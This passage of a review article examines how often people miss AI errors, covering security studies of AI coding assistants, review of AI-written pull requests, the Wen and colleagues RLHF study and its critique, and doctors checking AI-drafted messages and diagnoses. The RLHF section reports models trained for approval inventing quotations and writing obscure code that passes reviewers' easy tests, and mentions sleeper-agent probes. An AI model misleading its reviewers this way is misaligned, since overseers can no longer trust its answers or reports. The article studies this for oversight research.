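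| Task | Fully secure, with AI | Fully secure, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Participants with AI did worse on four of the five tasks. The C task gave mixed results, partly because some people solved an easier version that left less room for mistakes. The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the AI group's code "significantly less secure". The group without AI had 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points of its results. When Perry and colleagues controlled for background, the difference over all five tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). None of the differences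 on individual tasks met the stricter threshold that the researchers used to account for running several tests.

On every task, people with AI rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure code on the encryption task, the average self-rating for security was about 3.5 out of 5 with AI and 2.0 without it.

One participant's work on the message-signing task shows how this can happen. Codex supplied code that was insecure and lacked a line that loads a library. The participant ran the code, used the error message to add the missing line, wrote tests that checked whether the signatures worked, and submitted the program once it passed. Unsafe random numbers were the most common security mistake on this task, and such tests can't detect them.

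Participants were writing programs rather than judging finished ones, so these results don't measure how often people miss errors. A secure program might come from someone who caught Codex's mistake or from someone who was never shown one. Participants who had studied security copied less of Codex's output on some tasks. On the encryption task, they copied 9% of its outputs, compared with 22% for the others.

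### Later experiments on security

Other experiments used different tools and tasks, so they test the general claim but do not repeat Perry and colleagues' study. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) examined GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. Participants generally wrote more secure solutions with it on the harder of two problems. In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which came out shortly before Perry and colleagues' paper, 58 students wrote C code, and those with AI help made at most 10% more critical security mistakes than those without it.

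The newest of these experiments used professional developers and a stronger model. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 freelancers with at least a year's experience in Java. Each did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which gives a program access to an account without the user sharing their password.

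Copilot helped people write working code. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. But none of the assessed programs was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to security. In the connection task, every developer left out the check that a server's certificate matches its name, an omission that lets an attacker pose as the server. A program without this check still connects, so running it doesn't reveal the problem.

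The researchers had told all 44 developers that they would assess security. Afterwards, only 3 disagreed that they had solved the Copilot task securely, and 8 disagreed about the task they had done without AI. Most developers were too confident with or without AI. The difference between the two tasks was in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence, but it was not statistically significant.

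Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. When Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to the saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 uses of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard and 42% of the missing name checks, but it didn't mention three of the faults in the Gmail programs. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observation of them at work, similarly concludes that assistants leave out security measures unless someone asks for them.

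### Code review under rising volume

In companies, a developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. AI lets developers write these changes much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

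| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading. When people did review AI's work, they don't seem to have treated it more lightly. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to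 merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

If weaker review had let through many more serious faults, one might expect more reverts, which undo merged changes, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also call the merge rate essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%.

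A flat revert rate doesn't show that reviewers were catching errors. For a revert to happen, a change must contain a fault, the review must miss it, someone must notice it later, and that person must choose to undo the change and not write a fix. The revert rate is therefore roughly:

share of changes with a fault × miss rate of review × share of missed faults noticed later × share of noticed faults undone by a revert

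Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, review misses 40% of the faults, and people later notice half of the missed faults and revert half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is 1%. If the miss rate doubles to 80% but people notice only a quarter of the missed faults, because fewer of them are reading the code, the revert rate is still 1%. It is also 1% if the miss rate doubles while better models halve the share of faulty changes. Distinguishing these cases takes more than the revert rate, and He and colleagues had no independent record of which changes were faulty.

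Faults like those in Mousavi and colleagues' programs could stay in use for years without anyone reverting them. He and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Developers may have used AI for safer changes, and growth in the number of pull requests dilutes the share that are reverted. Reverts also miss gradual problems, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

The researchers also found that in the week after an AI-written pull request merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that the extra bug fixes came more from developers being busier than from faults in the AI-written code. This test can't link a fix to the change that caused the problem, and it leaves out fixes by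 colleagues.

Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, which grew 1.8 times by the same estimate. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, because they had no records from the company's bug tracker. To estimate the miss rate of the company's reviewers, someone would have to recheck a random sample of approved changes and count the faults.

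## Whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model for human approval leaves it with errors that reviewers tend to miss. Wen and colleagues had already tested this idea in a study presented at ICLR 2025, in which people judged small models' answers before and after such training. The share of wrong answers that people missed rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Other researchers who have since re-examined the code doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) caused the rise.

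### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, R*, scores what the developers want, such as correctness. Measuring it requires an answer key, a full set of tests or several experts with no time limit. The human reward is one rater's judgment under a time limit. The training reward comes from an automatic substitute for that rater, usually a reward model.

RLHF directly raises only the training reward, which stands in for human approval. Answers that score well but look bad to people do little harm, because people reject them. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to maximise ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, and got summaries that were barely readable. It is worse when the training reward shares the raters' weaknesses, because human ratings then rise with it while correctness stays the same. Wen and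 colleagues call this "U-sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry".

### The tasks and the raters

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues reduced each question from four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The average passage had about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so raters had to skim or search.

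Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for this task through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and gave each ten practice arguments to judge. They dropped those who did badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students, and all were native English speakers.

The second task used APPS, a collection of competition-style programming problems. The raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, chosen from an initial 20 after Wen and colleagues removed people who cheated or were careless. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The website blocked copying so that they couldn't paste the program into ChatGPT.

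Raters could also answer "unsure", and an unsure verdict on a wrong answer counts as a catch. For programs, pay discouraged this option:

| Verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater with a probability p of being right can expect to earn 1 + 8p dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars for claiming 75%. Full confidence pays better whenever p is above 1/6, so a rater interested only in money would always claim it. For this reason, Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence scores as probabilities.

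### The training

Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For questions, Wen and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on debate. For programs, they trained DeepSeek-Coder to imitate reference solutions. These trained models were the starting point, and the "before" figures describe their answers.

They then ran RLHF three times, twice on the question task with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on verdicts that people had given, without a time limit, on arguments about this kind of question. The other, more general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

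Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the programming run used a simple rule as its reward. Because students in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, meaning those that most of the starting model's programs passed. The rule's results correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). True correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. The rule therefore approximated the students' judgment fairly well, though the training used no human feedback.

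### Results before and after

For each task, raters judged the starting model's and the trained model's answers to 250 questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. No rater saw the same question twice.

| | Questions, reward model trained on this task | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
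| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. A developer who relied on the human ratings would have concluded that all three models had improved.

On the question task, random guessing would give a 50% error rate, and raters did somewhat better than that with the starting model. After RLHF with the reward model trained on this task, 58.5% of their verdicts were wrong, even though they had the passage in front of them.

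A higher miss rate could mean only that raters became more trusting, which would also make them flag fewer right answers. The reported figures allow a rough check. Let W be the share of all answers that are wrong and approved, and F the share that are right and flagged. The error rate is W + F. The approval rate is the share of right answers, minus F, plus W. If the share of right answers stays the same, then:

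change in W = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

change in F = (change in error rate − change in approval) / 2

For programs, the share of answers that were wrong but approved (W) rises by about 14 points and the share that were right but rejected (F) doesn't change, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, W rises by 8.4 points and F falls by 1.0. With the other reward model, W rises by 10.8 points and F by 4.8, so raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Each point of real change in correctness would shift these estimates by half a point. In all three runs, raters seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more inclined to approve.

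Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rate only on questions that both models got wrong. This keeps the comparison fair, since the trained model's errors might otherwise have been on harder questions. Each run had about 100 such questions. If each wrong answer had a single, independent verdict, the margin of error on the change in the miss rate would be about 13 points either way, and all three increases are larger than that.

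Most raters made more errors with the trained model, including 71% and 76% of raters in the two question runs and 90% of the students who checked programs. The evidence for programs is weaker because there were only ten students and the result just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model. On questions they used the full three minutes for both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

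### How wrong answers won approval

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out what had persuaded them. On the question task, both models invented evidence, but the starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, both models chose the same wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals. The starting model offered general reasoning about publishers' costs, while the trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and sums in billions of dollars. One rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

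Checking quotations didn't always help raters, because the trained model also used real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. Raters noticed these switches at once. The trained model's reasoning errors tended to be subtle confusions of cause and effect.

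On the programming task, students usually looked for a few familiar mistakes and then ran some simple tests. In one problem, a cinema clerk starts with no cash and has to give every customer the right change. The starting model's program looked back at earlier customers' banknotes without checking that there had been any. Students easily spotted this kind of mistake. The trained model's program included the check but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests a student wrote for it.

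Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of a student's three to five tests, while those from the starting model typically failed the first one. The trained model had never seen these tests, but it had been rewarded for passing easy tests, and students write easy tests. Passing them is weak evidence that the rest of the program works. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.1%, yet the student caught only the starting model's error.

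The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead, which was the only check these programs were good at passing.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears. It scored 99.3% at detecting the flawed code, on a scale where 50% is guessing. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that detect deliberately induced misbehaviour may fail to detect misbehaviour that arises unintentionally.

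### A control with a perfect reward

To test whether the imperfect reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with R*, which rewarded the question model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness went up, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The miss rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On questions, this training did not reward good arguments, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and raters often answered "unsure". On programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

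The control suggests that the rise in misses came from the reward, not the training algorithm. But it doesn't show whether the cause was a weakness that any reward based on human judgement would share or something specific to these rewards. The re-examination focuses on that question.

### Faults in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) intended to build on the study but came to question its evidence. They posted an early version of their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, then published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* in ICLR's blog post track.

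They first ran the original code for the question task with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, with the reward model's scores rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B in 88.5% of cases. With two options, a model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time regardless of the question, and correctness in the original runs stayed close to 50%.

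A likely reason is that the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens during training, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o estimated that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages were not enough. A model can't learn to answer correctly from passages that lack the needed information, even if it is rewarded for correct answers.

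The reward model had even less information. It scored each answer using the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. The reward model trained on this task was also trained on examples without passages. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

These two faults fit the behaviour Wen and colleagues found in the answers. If neither the model nor its scorer has access to the evidence, invented quotations carry no penalty and may earn a higher score.

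The faults in the programming task are milder. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think the limit may have favoured dense programs, because longer ones risked being cut off and marked wrong. This could explain some of the unreadable code. They did not rerun this experiment, and in the LessWrong version they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programs.

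### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup of one of the three runs, the question task with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because it could take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions, which now told it not to trust quotations that didn't match the passage.

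With these corrections, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a drop from about 52% to about 50% in the original run. The reward model's scores now rose along with accuracy.

Since they had changed several things at once, they ran another test that kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which shows that access to the passage greatly affected what the model could learn. But the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy did not return.

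This second result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the post's summary that the misbehaviour in the original run was "entirely due" to the missing passages. If it had been, hiding the passages again should have brought the misbehaviour back, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too. Chandna and colleagues didn't test these separately, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case, since it disappears with a newer model or with modest changes to the instructions.

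Their test also counts a model as misbehaving only if its accuracy falls while its reward rises. It would miss a model that stayed at 50% accuracy while its arguments became more persuasive, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human raters could have detected this, and the re-examination had none. Chandna and colleagues reason that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. This is plausible, and Wen and colleagues make the same assumption, but nobody measured how often people missed the corrected model's errors.

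Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in real products optimised for user feedback. Their doubts concern feedback from raters employed by developers and the size of the effect in a normal RLHF pipeline. They think the faults probably inflated the original figures considerably.

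### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The LessWrong version includes a reply from the original authors, who call the study a "model organism", a system built to show a certain behaviour so that researchers can examine it. On this view, the flaws in the reward were part of the design. The researchers never instructed or trained the models to deceive anyone, and no reward explicitly favoured deception. The reward for programs only reflected the limited time people have for writing tests, yet the models produced obscure code that passed the tests people wrote. They regard the step from a flawed reward to fooling real people as unintended.

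They defend their setup as realistic, saying that shortening texts is common in popular RLHF software and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also point to earlier debate experiments in which the judge had less information than the debaters.

Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine, or an opponent arguing the other side. Without such help, a judge can go only by how persuasive the argument is. They add that the paper never mentions the shortened or missing passages. This is nearly right. A table in the paper's appendix leaves the passage out of its list of what the reward model received. But the table also leaves it out of the list for the trained model,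 which did receive the beginning of the passage, so few readers would have concluded that the reward model never saw it.

The defence that the flaws were deliberate is also hard to reconcile with the paper. Wen and colleagues contrasted their work with studies that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked" and described their own practices as standard and innocuous. Their point about hurried raters is partly fair, since people do approve long documents that they haven't read. But the raters in their experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so a reward model without the passage simulates a rater in a much worse position.

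### Which figures hold up

The dispute is about how the models were trained, not how people judged the answers. Raters had the full passage or could run the program, and correctness was checked against an answer key or a large set of tests. The miss rates are therefore sound measures of how often these raters accepted these wrong answers.

The "before" figures (41.0% and 46.7% on questions, 29.6% on programs) don't depend on the disputed rewards, because no reward model was used to train the starting models. But the starting model for questions probably also answered without seeing most of the passage, which would explain its preference for B. If so, its wrong answers were more like guesses with arguments attached than misreadings of the full text, and raters might catch more or fewer of them. Wen and colleagues also counted only questions that the trained model got wrong too, so the later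 training partly determined which of the starting model's errors were counted. The two "before" figures for questions differ by almost 6 points although they describe the same starting model, which gives an idea of how much the choice of questions and raters can matter.

The "after" figures show that careful, paid raters can accept two-thirds or more of the wrong answers to questions when a model's arguments have been optimised to sound right. This holds however the model came to produce such arguments, and someone could deliberately train a model this way to mislead reviewers.

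For questions, the evidence that ordinary RLHF caused the rise is weak. One of the two question runs gave quite different results once the model and the reward model could read the passage, and the other has the same faults. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% on programs is more reliable because the known faults there are smaller, but it comes from ten students, one small model and an automatic rule in place of human feedback. It is good evidence that rewarding a model for passing the checks people usually make can produce errors those checks miss. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens when developers train on people's actual preferences.

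Better training could make models more accurate but leave errors that are harder to spot. Suppose the starting model gets 50 questions out of 100 wrong and raters miss 45% of those errors, so they approve about 23 wrong answers. Training like that in the corrected experiment leaves 28 wrong answers. If raters still miss 45%, they approve about 13. If the remaining errors are as persuasive as those in the original experiment and raters miss 70%, they approve about 20, which removes most of the benefit of higher accuracy. To find out which miss rate is more realistic, researchers would have to give raters wrong answers from a corrected model, before and after RLHF, and count how many they miss.

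## Doctors checking AI-drafted messages and AI diagnoses

A doctor who doubts a sentence in an AI-drafted reply to a patient has to check it against the patient's record or medical knowledge, while a programmer who doubts an AI's answer can run the code. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can write to their doctors. Several large systems have begun adding a language model that drafts the replies. The doctor can edit the draft, send it as it is or write a new one.

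### Planted errors in replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors find the errors in such drafts. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The researchers then checked whether the errors remained in the replies the doctors "sent".

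For each error in the AI drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it properly, a miss rate of 65% to 75%, according to Epocrates. Some drafts with errors went out unedited, and all but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error. Some of the errors had serious implications for safety, according to Medical Economics.

With only 20 doctors, the margin of error on the miss rate for any one draft is about 20 percentage points either way. One doctor caught all four errors, which hints that some doctors read more carefully than others, though a single case proves little. If every doctor had the same 30% chance of catching each error, a given doctor would have a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of catching all four, and the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is about 15%.

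Biro and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the doctor's edits dealt with it, so a doctor who sensed something odd but only softened the sentence was counted as missing the error. This is stricter than asking raters to flag a wrong answer, but it measures what reaches the patient. It also makes false alarms hard to count, because doctors edit correct drafts too, to adjust the tone or add a personal remark.

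Medical Economics reports that primary care doctors welcome the drafts as a way to save time, and Epocrates notes that the drafts can ease the mental burden of answering messages. This approval is weak evidence that the drafts are safe, because a doctor who misses an error has no reason to think less of the tool.

### How doctors use drafts in practice

In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were wrong, which may be more than doctors see at work. In one of the 23 studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, six radiation oncologists examined GPT-4's replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. They judged that about 7% carried a risk of severe harm or death, which is a rough guide to how often real drafts are dangerous.

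Doctors also ignore most drafts. In three studies inside working health systems, staff used 12%, 20% and 17.5% of drafts, and the last figure later rose to 35.8%. In that third study, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A doctor who discards a draft can't pass on its errors. If 7% of drafts are dangerous, and doctors use 20% of those drafts and miss 70% of the errors in the ones they use, about 1 message in 100 would get a dangerous reply. The true figure could be lower, since doctors may be more likely to discard the worst drafts and may notice dangerous errors more easily than minor ones. It could also rise as doctors use more drafts.

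It is also uncertain whether drafts save time. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a newer analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers built a tool that compares AI drafts with real replies, and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than writing the message themselves would take. If checking a draft properly takes that long, doctors who are short of time have a reason to skim it.

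### Natural errors in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October preprint, reports a trial that counted errors a language model made on its own in documents for real patients. Researchers at a children's emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either put together from standard templates or drafted by a model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-drafted documents.

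Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the record (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (roughly 61% to 93% for the added statements and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations).

Medical shorthand is often ambiguous. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. A doctor who has just treated a child is likely to notice a statement about something that never happened, but may miss a wrong expansion of an abbreviation because it appears where they expect a medical term. Yesil similarly says that doctors skim past expansions that are plausible but false.

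About 20 errors of these two kinds therefore remained in the 58 signed documents, although doctors had edited most of them. The researchers judged that none of the remaining discrepancies in the doctors' records had serious consequences, but with only 58 documents, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the AI-drafted documents about as well as the conventional ones.

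Junior clinicians caught a much smaller share of errors in a simulation. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports that they detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. They had less experience than the doctors in the other studies, and because the encounters were simulated, they couldn't check the text against their own memory of a visit.

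### Missing information

A draft can also mislead by leaving something out, such as an allergy the patient mentioned. Omissions are common in notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of errors. In their own audit of 565 notes by three commercial products, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

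Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, though this comparison is based on only four drafts. An omission leaves no wrong sentence to notice, but a doctor who reads a patient's message usually has some idea of what a good reply should contain, which could make an omission easier to spot. To find omissions in a long note about an hour's consultation, the same doctor would have to remember everything the patient said.

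AI systems that check notes did detect added or altered statements much better than omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and asked AI judges to score each note. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Performance improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the two best methods detected only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. They also failed when the missing fact was mentioned again elsewhere in the note. Hospitals therefore can't yet rely on automatic checks to find the errors their doctors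 miss.

Doctors' own notes are not complete enough to use as the reference for counting omissions. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians wrote for two public collections of consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These counts may be too high, because AI models did the auditing and a good short note may leave details out on purpose. But an experiment that treated the clinicians' notes as correct would sometimes mark an AI's note as wrong for including a true fact.

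Doctors' edits can also make AI drafts slightly less complete. In a South Korean comparison reported in JUCM, six emergency doctors each wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited AI drafts for the same cases. On a 1-to-5 scale for completeness, the unedited drafts scored 4.34, the edited notes 4.23 and the handwritten notes 4.03.

### Radiologists and a supposed AI

Doctors who use AI for diagnosis face a different task from those who edit a draft, since they can usually form their own opinion of the case. The best-known study showing that this doesn't protect them from AI errors was done before most doctors had used a language model. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had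 chosen it, and it was wrong on some mammograms.

Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced, 24.8% for those with moderate experience and 45.5% for the most experienced. Some of these errors may not have come from following the suggestion, since a radiologist could reject it and still choose a neighbouring category that was also wrong.

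Whether such an AI does more good than harm depends on how often it is right. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, R the radiologist's accuracy in those cases and W the accuracy when the AI is wrong, then:

overall accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W

The least experienced radiologists get about 80% of cases right when the AI is right (R) and about 20% when it is wrong (W). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of cases right. If they would get 70% right without it, the AI helps only if it is right in more than five cases out of six, since 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%.

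Accurate systems can therefore help despite over-reliance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a breast-screening trial of 105,934 Swedish women. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their workload fell by 44%. Sánchez considers the evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance weaker, because it comes from single studies or limited designs. One of those studies suggests that routine use of AI can weaken doctors' own skills over time. After doctors had routinely used AI in colonoscopy, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who lose this skill may also become worse at noticing when the AI is wrong. But the study compared the same service before and after, so something else could have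 caused the fall.

### Does an explanation help doctors find the error?

Language models can explain a diagnosis, which might help a doctor judge it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a description of about 55 words and one or more CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis in their own words.

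The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason;
- a step-by-step explanation that ended in a diagnosis.

The researchers left GPT-4's natural errors in place. The last two columns of the table show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when that diagnosis was wrong.

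| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | up 5.0 points | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | up 2.5 points | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | up 12.2 points | no such cases | 30.4% |

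Only the step-by-step format improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this well. Radiologists who read a wrong step-by-step explanation repeated its diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw a wrong diagnosis with almost no explanation.

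The improvement may have come mainly from cases that GPT-4 got right. A reasoned explanation can persuade a doctor to accept a correct diagnosis that looked doubtful, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this second effect in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the others. When they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, the three AI groups had similar results (89.6%, 95.8% and 94.0%, against 77.6% without AI), and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

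The ranked list led to the most over-reliance, although doctors learn to list several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was lower on the list. Radiologists still mostly gave GPT-4's first choice. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, so length can't explain the difference.

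These rates are based on only five wrong diagnoses in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third, so one unusually tempting mistake could change them a good deal. A match also doesn't prove that the radiologist followed the AI, because some would have made the same wrong diagnosis without it.

Less experienced people may gain even less from explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Explanations can also increase over-reliance among fact-checkers.

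### Deliberately wrong advice from a language model

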